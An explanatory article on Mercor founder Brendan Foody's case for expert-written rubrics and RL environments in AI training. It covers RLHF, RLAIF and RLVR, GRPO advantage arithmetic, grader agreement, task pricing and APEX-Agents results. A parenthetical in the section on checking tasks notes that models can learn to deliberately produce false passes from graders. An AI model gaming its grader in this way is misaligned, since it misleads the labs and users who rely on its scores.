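# Brendan Foody's case for expert human data and reinforcement-learning environments in frontier AI training

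## Foody's argument and the move from crowd labels to expert graders

Brendan Foody is the co-founder and chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires lawyers, doctors, bankers, programmers and other professionals to produce data for AI developers. Much of that data consists of tasks for a model to attempt and written criteria for grading its attempts. Foody started Mercor in 2023 with two school friends, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, as a hiring platform that matched foreign engineers with technology companies. According to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026), Mercor changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to make training data.

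Mercor has grown very fast. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced on 10 November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and put its network at more than five million experts. Far fewer are at work. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June and that most of its work so far has been for frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*.

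The $2 billion is gross revenue, which, according to the investment-research firm Sacra, includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors. Those payments, at $4 million a day, come to about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters of the revenue. Foody still profits if the labs believe the argument below. Nieva (2026), in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*, estimated that a $20 billion valuation would leave each of the three founders with about $4.3 billion.

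### The argument

An eval, short for evaluation, is a set of tasks with a way to score each attempt. A verifier does the scoring. It may be a program that checks whether code runs, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a model applies to an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts each task many times and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

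1. Reinforcement learning can saturate any eval. To saturate an eval is to score so near the maximum that it no longer tells models apart. In June 2025 Foody's *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (2025) predicted that models would be able to do this to any evaluation at all.

2. What people have measured therefore limits progress. If labs can train a model to pass any test, the work that agents still do badly is the work for which nobody has written a test. Foody complained to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025, that researchers were concentrating on academic exams such as olympiad mathematics while customers wanted a medical diagnosis or a legal draft.

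3. In most fields only people can measure what lies beyond a model's ability. Foody compares a model that grades itself to a person marking their own homework. In a talk from mid-2026, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he took the case of a lab that wants to improve Anthropic's Fable. Fable might get half the rubric criteria right and half wrong, he said, and that is too much noise to train on. He allows exceptions: mathematics, some code, computer security (where one agent can attack what another defends), and any case where a stronger model teaches a weaker one.

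4. Expert work therefore stays the bottleneck while people can do tasks that agents cannot. Foody told Cowen that models were quickly learning to automate perhaps 50 or 75 percent of what experts do, but would need human expertise for the last 25 percent for a very long time. In the 2026 talk he named the next gaps. One is tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Another is work with colleagues, which most people tell him makes up 60 or 70 percent of their tasks, and which he puts at about 1 percent of evals.

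Even if reinforcement learning can master any eval, models may still learn to do work that no eval measures, because training on some tasks can improve a model at others. Foody himself told the Sequoia audience that a model trained on 1,800 of Mercor's office tasks also did better on other benchmarks. The economy needs fewer evals the more skill carries over in this way.

Foody's claim about human graders also has a weakness. He says it is true "almost definitionally" because measuring what a model cannot do requires abilities the model lacks. But judging a legal memo takes different abilities from writing one, so a model may be able to judge memos it could not have written.

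### What people supply in each method

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large corpus. Everything after that is post-training, and labs have asked people for quite different kinds of help with it over the past few years.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, and the model learns to produce answers like those. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined the two methods in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

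OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used for SFT. For about 33,000 prompts, they also ranked between four and nine model-written answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. OpenAI modelled the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability is one half if the scores are equal, and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. A ranking of nine answers gives the reward model 36 such pairs to learn from. In the last step, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT version.

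The method worked well enough that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The labelers contributed careful general judgment. OpenAI screened them for how they handled sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers, but not for their profession. They agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, so the signal was noisy even for everyday requests. This kind of labeling would break down for a merger agreement, where a lay reader can tell which draft sounds better but has little idea which one is right.

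Anthropic then developed reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model guided by written principles makes some of the comparisons that people had made. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced the method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The model being trained first answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against a principle from a short list (the "constitution"), and rewrites it. Anthropic fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a feedback model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices, then proceeds as in RLHF.

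People wrote the principles and still supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, while the model generated roughly 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. By the end of 2022, Anthropic had shown that a page of rules could replace a very large number of human labels, at least for judging whether an answer is harmful. Foody cites this work as one origin of the rubrics Mercor now sells. A rubric is also a set of written standards that a model applies, but an expert writes it for a single task.

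Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead of preferences to score each attempt. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI, named the method in *Tulu 3*, where a model earned a reward on a mathematics problem only if its answer matched the known one. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to produce its o1 model, but it gave few details. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a fuller recipe with its R1 model, which practiced on mathematics with checkable answers and on code with tests. People supply the problems and the means of checking the answers, but they do not have to write solutions because the model produces the attempts. Foody describes RLVR as "a bet on synthetic data" for this reason.

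Most professional work has no answer key, though. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be very useful, while AI had improved faster at programming because a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies set out to build comparable tests for everything else, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as doing a job well.

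### Experts in the labs' own documents

Foody divides the market's history into two eras. The first, starting in 2020, used cheap crowdsourced examples and preference labels. The second began with a "giant transition" to highly skilled experts as the industry headed into 2024. Mercor's first big project in this second era, he says, was deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report.

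The early part of this account is roughly right. Anthropic's first RLHF work used people from Upwork and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowdsourcing site. InstructGPT's 40 screened contractors were more a small team than a crowd, but they were not hired for professional knowledge. Experts were also involved before 2024, though in a different role. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that more than 50 specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get the model to behave dangerously before its release.

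The best evidence for the later part is a pair of evaluations that OpenAI published in 2025. For *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a model applies the criteria. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, build 1,320 tasks from their own work. Both projects closely match the expert measurement that Foody describes. But OpenAI presents them as measurements and doesn't say in either paper how much similar material goes into training.

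The labs disclose little about training itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists information from "human trainers" among its data sources without further detail. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors, and briefly describes crowd workers (Anthropic's term), who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither document gives the number of experts, their share of the data or the amount spent.

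The large figures come from the press and from Foody. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments, simulated workplaces in which an agent practises. Foody told the Sequoia audience that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, and gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task. At that price, 50,000 tasks would bring in $100 million a month from a single lab. Mercor's entire revenue was then running at about $167 million a month, so a lab that buys that many tasks presumably pays much less for most of them. Foody's full price range is $50 to $10,000. The claim that Harvard Lampoon humorists were making Claude funnier also comes from an interview with Foody, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing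 companies in history*.

A security breach at Mercor in March 2026 showed how much the labs hand to outside suppliers. Hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data, and Lazarus reports that it included internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement-learning pipelines, which a lab would normally guard closely. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. But Foody told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since then, and that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla, a group that includes Meta, were customers. In any case, Mercor's annualized revenue doubled in the four months before July. Lazarus reads this as either remarkable loyalty or a sign that the labs have nowhere else to go at such a scale.

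Preference labels are still in use, and some now come from experts, so Foody's history is misleading in suggesting that one kind of data replaced another. In *GDPval*, professionals compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. Foody told the Sequoia audience that preference labels can be used to check automatic graders. When Cowen objected, drawing on Kant, that no rubric can capture taste, Foody fell back on RLHF, in which people with taste would choose between pairs of answers until the model picked up their preferences.

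AI feedback has also spread. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both RLHF and RLAIF among its methods. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained reasoning models to follow a written safety policy, using another model as the judge and no human-written answers. Both labs had therefore found ways to need fewer human labels in safety training during the period when Foody says they were turning to human experts, though the leaked Anthropic records suggest that people still label some safety data.

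Crowd workers have not disappeared, either. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is a large share for a site of this kind, but the other 70 percent are not experts.

### What the experts earn

Cowen opened his interview by asking why Mercor had advertised $150 an hour for a poet. Foody answered that the poet teaches the model once, and the lab then applies the skill across billions of users. Teaching the skill is a fixed cost, so the cost per user falls as more people use it. A poet who works 100 hours at $150 an hour costs $15,000, which is less than two thousandths of a cent per user across a billion users.

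Foody expects the same logic to reorganise office work. An investment banker who now repeats much the same analysis every couple of weeks would instead teach an agent once how to do it. Foody told Cowen he would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years. Mercor applies this logic to data as well. It has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, since it makes little sense for ten labs to build the same thing.

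This is in some tension with the idea of a lasting bottleneck. If people teach each skill only once, demand for teachers lasts only as long as there are skills left to teach. Foody in effect replies that the number of skills is enormous. He counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with workflows that nobody has yet evaluated a model on, and adds that every company has its own systems, policies and standards.

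The poet's arithmetic explains what a lab could afford to pay, but not what it does pay. In 2025 Mercor ran a project for Meta called Musen, which employed some 5,000 labelers at its peak. They analysed video for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Those platforms have billions of users, so F/N was tiny for the labelers too, yet their base pay was $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited them to join a very similar one at $16 an hour, as Futurism's *Short Changed* reports. A Mercor spokeswoman called the contractors' claims "inaccurate". The poet presumably earns more than the video labelers because the poet is harder to replace.

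Some of the work is "highly paid." Mercor gives $90 an hour as its average contracted rate, and elsewhere says that its professionals earn more than $95 on average. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters across the industry were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Advertised rates for lawyers, doctors and financiers vary enormously between platforms, from $24 to $300 an hour in early December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

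Mercor also still recruits generalists. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, reprints an email from late November inviting him to write prompts and reference answers and grade a model's general reasoning. It requires no particular credential and gives typical pay as $40 to $70 an hour. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing for a leading lab's project, offers $50 to $60 to people with a good degree and a few years' experience. These rates are far higher than Musen paid, but the tasks in Horgan's email are close to what OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

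An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when the hours are few and uncertain. Foody counted 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026, an average of six to seven hours a week for each of the roughly 30,000 people who work through Mercor in a given week. Mercor's figures are not fully consistent. Dividing its daily payouts by those hours gives about $145 an hour, well above either published average, perhaps because payouts had grown by the summer. A former content marketer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya took a Mercor contract after AI had automated much of her old job. She joined several hundred people writing sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them, and she liked the work and the pay. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over.

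## How experts build rubrics and RL environments

People in the industry often confuse rubrics, evals and RL environments, partly because a single team of experts may build all three together.

Each criterion in a rubric is a short statement that a grader can mark true or false of an answer. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Mercor's benchmark of office work, allowed only criteria that an answer must meet to be complete. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of legal and financial questions from Scale AI, experts instead gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, so an answer could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, for example.

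A rubric grades one task, while an eval is a collection of tasks, some of which may be graded with a unit test or an answer key instead of a rubric. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, define an RL environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. They count tasks separately, while Foody treats them as part of the environment. A mathematics problem needs no environment because the model only has to write an answer, but an agent that books flights needs one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that such an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

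A lab can use the same task and verifier to measure a model or train it. It can average the scores to measure performance, or use them to update the model's weights. It can also use the successful trajectories (the full records of attempts) as examples for supervised fine-tuning. An employee at one supplier told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. So although Foody calls this the era of evals, buyers seem to want mostly training environments.

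A lab that trains on a test can no longer trust the result, so the terms of Mercor's *APEX–Agents* dataset forbid training on it. To improve an open model's score on the benchmark, Mercor and a company called Applied Compute trained the model on 874 different tasks in 50 different worlds (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026, *Expert data drives model performance*).

### Worlds, apps and tasks

Foody divides an RL environment into worlds, apps and tasks. In his talk for Sequoia Capital he went through a legal example.

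The world is everything a lawyer would have available on a real project. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a case they worked on, then outline its data room, the shared store of documents behind a deal or dispute. The outline covers messages, emails and files, down to the file sizes. Models then help fill it in. Foody compares the lawyers at this stage to software engineers who direct coding agents instead of writing all the code themselves.

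The apps are working copies of office software, in this case Google Workspace, through which the agent reads and edits the documents. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says a cloned website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product like Slack. A lab can reuse a copy for later models if it works, but a researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers sell buggy ones.

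The task is a prompt with a verifier. Foody's prompt asks for the maximum total liability of Sterling Oil Tankers International Limited, compared with that of Cooper Jefferies Energy Corporation, under the Oil and Petroleum Act. The agent has to find the relevant facts in the data room and apply the law to them. The lawyers also write the rubric, which describes what an accurate answer would contain.

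The original APEX-Agents took even more human work than this. Mercor recruited 256 experts with an average of almost 13 years' experience and put them in teams, with roles such as partner and analyst. One expert in each team played the customer. Each team spent five to ten days carrying out a project from start to finish, with members emailing each other and producing spreadsheets, reports and slides. These projects gave Mercor 33 worlds with an average of 166 files each.

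The experts then wrote 480 tasks, split evenly between investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They could test draft tasks on leading models and revise the drafts to make them harder. Each task has a rubric, with an average of 4.06 criteria, and a reference answer that an expert has checked against the rubric. Other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch. They found minor problems in 10 percent of those tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task, less than the 1.70 hours that experts had estimated.

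A model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades each criterion separately. It is given the agent's output but not the steps the agent took to produce it. To test the model, experts independently labelled 747 checks (249 criteria, each applied to answers from three models). Its grades matched theirs on 736, or 98.5 percent. It wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed four.

That is impressive, but these tasks are fairly easy to grade once someone has written the rubric. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require a message rather than a file, and 92 have only one criterion. One requires a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The hard part is finding and combining the right numbers, and the rubric is close to an answer key. Foody's own example of a difficult verifier is one that grades a slide deck, because the expert must anticipate perhaps ten good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. Only five tasks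 in APEX-Agents require a new presentation.

Even narrow questions can be ambiguous. In September 2026, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues cut the APEX-Agents benchmark to 240 tasks (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). Mercor's experts had audited each task three times, partly to ensure it had a single correct answer that an agent could find in the files.

### How graded attempts teach a model

Labs don't publish exactly how they train their best models, but a common open method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from DeepSeek. GRPO treats a model's attempts at one task as a group and compares each with the rest. In the version that *Dr. MAS* (2026) sets out, each attempt gets an "advantage":

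advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the oil-tanker question, and two pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.33. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. Training then makes the steps in the two passing attempts more likely and the steps in the other 14 slightly less likely. A pass gets a larger advantage when passes are rarer, so if eight attempts had passed, each pass would have got only +1.

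If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The open-source training system *DAPO* (2025) therefore drops both kinds of task and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results.

Foody's rule of thumb follows from this. When someone in the Sequoia audience asked how to tell if the underlying model is the limit, he said to look at the gap between Pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt, and Pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If the model gets all 16 totally wrong, he thinks it's "sort of hopeless". Ideally, it fails on the first try but succeeds once or twice in 16, as in the example above.

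The rule is only a rough guide. A model that solves a task 12.5 percent of the time will pass at least once in 16 attempts about 88 percent of the time. At a 1 percent success rate, this falls to about 15 percent, so most but not all of the computing is wasted. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accept one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Another wanted to include a few tasks that the model never solves at first, because it may learn to solve them as training continues. However, according to *POPE* (2026), training stalls when the chance of any success in a group of attempts is close to zero, even with larger batches or longer runs.

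Sixteen attempts also give a rather noisy estimate of difficulty. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 mathematics problems, five times. Of 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one run, a model given 128 tries at each solved 116 at least once. Because the model was so small, the numbers may not carry over to frontier models, but the sampling problem will.

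Difficulty also depends on the model. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), switching from one OpenAI model to another moved nearly a third of about 15,000 problems between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Letting the second model write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 16,000 cut the share of hard problems from 33.1 to 10.6 percent. This benefits Mercor because models may soon solve last year's ideal tasks on every attempt and learn nothing from them, and labs then need harder ones.

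Rubrics help with hard tasks because they allow partial credit. On the APEX-Agents leaderboard an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, but Vidgen and colleagues point out that the share of criteria met can be more useful for training. Suppose again that all 16 attempts fail, but four of them meet two of the four criteria and the other 12 meet none. If the reward is the share of criteria met, those four get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. The model can then learn from the failed attempts, so Foody's rule matters less.

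### Checking and pricing the tasks

A wrong score does the most damage on hard tasks. If all 16 attempts fail and the judge passes one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, and the model learns from nothing but the mistake. The APEX-Agents judge wrongly passed 1.3 percent of the criteria that answers had failed. On a task with one criterion, if such errors are independent, about one in five groups of 16 failures would contain a false pass. (Models can also learn to produce such errors deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

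Foody's safeguard is a process he calls trajectory analysis. Mercor has the model it wants to improve attempt a task ten times and scores each attempt. Quality-control agents and human reviewers then check whether the scores match what the task was meant to reward. Foody wants the rubric to rank 100 attempts in the same order people would. Ten attempts should expose a rubric that is often wrong, but a flaw that affects one attempt in 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among them.

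Anthropic advises that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it 100 times out of 100. The prompt may omit something the grader checks for, such as where to save a file.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the real difficulty is managing them and controlling quality. This counts somewhat against Foody's argument, though perhaps not against his company, since Mercor sells management of experts as well as access to them.

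Mercor charges from $50 to $10,000 a task, depending partly on its costs. In Foody's example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, to which it adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. If the $2,000 legal task costs $1,500 to make, the expert gets three-quarters of the price, about the same as contractors' share of Mercor's revenue. Foody also bases prices on what the improvement is worth to the customer, and some customers will pay a great deal to reach the top of a leaderboard.

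Other suppliers charge similar amounts. Barber and Denain heard that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, with rare cases reaching $20,000, and that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task in training. At that rate, a bad $200 task wastes far more in computing than its purchase price. But Mercor's training run on 1,800 office tasks used about $500,000 of computing, or less than $280 a task, while the tasks themselves would have cost $3.6 million at $2,000 each.

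### When experts disagree

Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. In practice they often don't.

Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as valid, but experts agreed much less about whether a particular answer met them. When two experts graded models' answers on 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589. The best model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

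The equivalent figure for the APEX-Agents judge, calculated from its 747 checks, is about 0.96. That compares a model with one set of expert labels, so it doesn't show how often two experts would differ. Still, the gap is large, most likely because APEX-Agents criteria tend to name a specific number or conclusion, while PRBench also grades how well an answer handles uncertainty and how useful it would be in practice.

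Medical evaluations show a similar pattern. In *MATRI* (2026), three professionals graded a maternal-health assistant. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.45 on correctness but 0.14 on the quality of communication. Smaller criteria can improve agreement. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automatic grader using many small true-or-false criteria reached a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for a grader applying broad principles.

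Disagreement among graders matters more in training than in measurement, because a benchmark can average over several graders, but a model in training is rewarded by whichever judge the lab has chosen. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if experts can't apply a rubric consistently, a model that copies one expert's decisions may learn "an unstable convention" instead of the quality the lab cares about.

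Poetry is hard to break into small criteria. Foody told Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that a poet could write a rubric much as a professor does for an essay. It might give points for evoking an idea the prompt calls for, or for a certain style, and deduct points for saying the wrong thing. He said that poetry is "very unbounded" and that such a rubric would be hard to write and apply. He also said he wants his poets to disagree to some extent, since too much consensus would miss unusual cases, but that disagreement would make a poem a bad task by Anthropic's test.

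Foody had said he wanted rubrics from people with exceptional taste. Cowen brought up Kant's *Critique of Judgment* in response. If no rubric can capture taste, those people can't put theirs into one. Cowen suggested that Foody was hoping for a free lunch.

Foody's fallback, preference comparisons, partly answers the objection, because a poet can choose the better poem without being able to say why. But a standard reward model gives each poem a single score. If half the poets prefer one poem and half prefer the other, it will score them equally, which erases the disagreement Foody wanted to keep. Kant also denied that other people's approval could prove a poem beautiful. His example was a young poet who keeps admiring his own verses whatever the public or his friends say.

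Someone also has to decide whose preferences a rubric should reflect. Cowen mentioned studies in which readers often preferred AI poems to human ones, though people with "taste" thought the AI poems were worse. Foody said that Mercor generally thinks about what heavy users of AI products would want, and granted that the top 1 percent of poets might disagree. He left the balance to researchers and product leaders at the labs. Cowen, who doesn't much trust contemporary poets, wondered whether labs should take their standards from the periods when an art was at its best. Foody guessed that models would eventually learn the taste of every era and match it to each user.

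A poet is worth paying $150 an hour if a lab wants poems that most users would not have chosen, or if the poet can predict users' preferences more accurately than their clicks can. If neither is true, it's not obvious why the lab needs the poet, because it can ask users directly. ChatGPT already shows some users two responses and asks which they prefer.

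## Whether reinforcement learning can master any evaluation

In January 2026 the best agent completed 24.0 percent of the tasks in APEX-Agents, Mercor's office-work benchmark. By late November the best score was 84.2 percent, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor changed the benchmark in September, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. This limits how well they support Foody's first premise, that models will be able to saturate any eval.

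Version 1.1 keeps only 240 of the 480 tasks, and Mercor's experts added missing information to the emails and files that an agent can search. Mercor also repaired some of the tools, told agents in the prompt to look for context in the files, and switched to a new judge model. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The new judge tends to lower them, because it gives no credit for hedged answers and wrongly fails more correct answers than a simpler judge did (8.0 percent against 5.3 percent). If those errors were spread evenly, a perfect agent would fail more than a quarter of tasks with four criteria. The best agents already do better than that, so the errors are probably concentrated in awkward cases.

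Comparisons within one version are safer, and they show very fast progress on both. Mercor's *Model releases* reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash later scored 49.6 percent on the original tasks, about twice the best score in January. On version 1.1, the best score rose from 68.6 percent on 8 September to 84.2 percent in late November, which halved the failure rate in under three months.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the benchmark separately. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 452 tasks with three attempts at each, so the task set is presumably close to Mercor's original. Its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* puts Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1 percent, within three points of Mercor's figure. The top score is only 59.1 percent, for Qwen4 Max, but none of the models that lead Mercor's leaderboard are in the top three, most likely because Artificial Analysis hasn't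 tested them. The agreement on Gemini suggests that Mercor runs its tests fairly. But both firms used Mercor's tasks and rubrics, so the agreement can't reveal flaws in them.

Scores have risen more slowly on APEX-1, Mercor's older benchmark, in which a model answers a professional question in a single response using documents in its prompt. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 led in late November 2025, meeting 67.0 percent of the rubric criteria on average. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon led with 81.1 percent.

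The best scores on other benchmarks vary a lot. Several models get every problem right on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, is 98.2 percent. But the best score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming from July 2024, is 57.4 percent. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks from May 2026, it is 27.4 percent.

These low scores don't refute Foody. He wrote that models "will be able to" saturate any evaluation, without saying by when or at what cost, and labs may never have tried to train for SciCode. It's hard to see what result would count against a claim this open-ended.

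### The October 2025 forecast

Foody did once give a timeline. In October 2025 he said on Conversations with Tyler that he would be "shocked" if enormously capable models did not arrive within six to twelve months, or by October 2026 at the latest. He specified "lots of tool use with very long horizon tasks".

He was right about tool use. APEX-Agents tasks depend on it, and the best agent was completing more than two-thirds of them by September.

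APEX-Agents can't settle the other half of the forecast, about long tasks, because its own tasks are too short. Foody had just described long tasks as ones that might take a person 50 or 100 hours, but the experts who wrote the benchmark's tasks estimated an average of 1.82 hours, according to Vidgen and colleagues. In mid-2026 Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that developers mostly weren't yet training agents on tasks of more than ten hours. ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, provides better evidence. An agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to rebuild the program from scratch. Some of the programs are as large as the database SQLite, which would surely take one person far more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds on 20.0 percent of the tasks, Mercor reports. So some models can do very long tasks, at least in software, but not yet reliably.

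### Three training runs

Leaderboards also don't show why a model improved. A new model may be larger than the last one, or have learned from better text before reinforcement learning began. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* says popular benchmarks reflect how labs train at the time, so a rising score on office work may simply mean that labs have focused their training on it. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, a sceptical essay, accepts that better RL environments will drive much of the progress over a year or two. It argues that this won't push progress above its usual trend, because the trend has always consisted of advances that seemed just as important to the people making them.

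Mercor has better evidence from three experiments in which someone took an open model, trained it on Mercor's tasks and tested it on APEX-Agents.

In the first, in January 2026, Applied Compute, a company that builds custom agents for businesses, trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks, going through them once. Before training, the model passed 3.8 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Training nearly doubled that rate and tripled the rate in corporate law, according to Foody and colleagues. One legal task was to check whether a company's payouts to shareholders complied with US tax law. The original model read a few files, assumed that the payouts matched the ownership stakes, and wrote a professional-looking memo approving them. The trained model spent nine steps reading the tax code, checked the payouts with short programs, and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder.

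In February, Applied Compute trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) announced in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that the model then scored 26.6 percent in corporate law, the highest on the leaderboard. Foody told the Sequoia audience that GLM-4.7 had scored 4.7 percent before this $500,000 run.

The striking gain in law may come partly from a change of harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to a footnote, Mercor tested the original models in one harness and the trained model in a simpler one. Foody and colleagues say the first harness often gives better results, which would make the true gain even larger. It's hard to be sure without testing the original and trained models in the same harness.

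Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes the third run, from September, which used 1,928 tasks and an open-source training system, SkyRL. The run raised the score of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, a little above the best score in the world eight months earlier. This is the easiest of the three runs to check, because Mercor published the training script, the trained models and records of their attempts, though not the training tasks, which it sells.

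Mercor ran or commissioned all three experiments and profits if they succeed, but the basic result is believable. None of the training tasks or their simulated workplaces appeared in the benchmark, so the models can't have memorized the answers. However, they practised on tasks of exactly the same form, with the same kinds of files, applications and rubrics.

Much of what the models learned seems to have been how to work in that setting. Before the February training, GLM-4.7 ran code in 19 percent of its attempts, often failed to open the right documents and sometimes kept repeating a broken command. Afterwards it ran code in 98 percent of attempts and needed an average of 43 steps instead of 72. These skills are useful, but it isn't clear that an expert in corporate law is the right person to teach them.

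The experiments also don't compare these results with those of the same model trained on a similar number of tasks written by non-experts or by another model. That comparison matters most for Mercor's business. Without it, the results show that reinforcement learning on Mercor's tasks works, but not how much of the gain depends on the experts.

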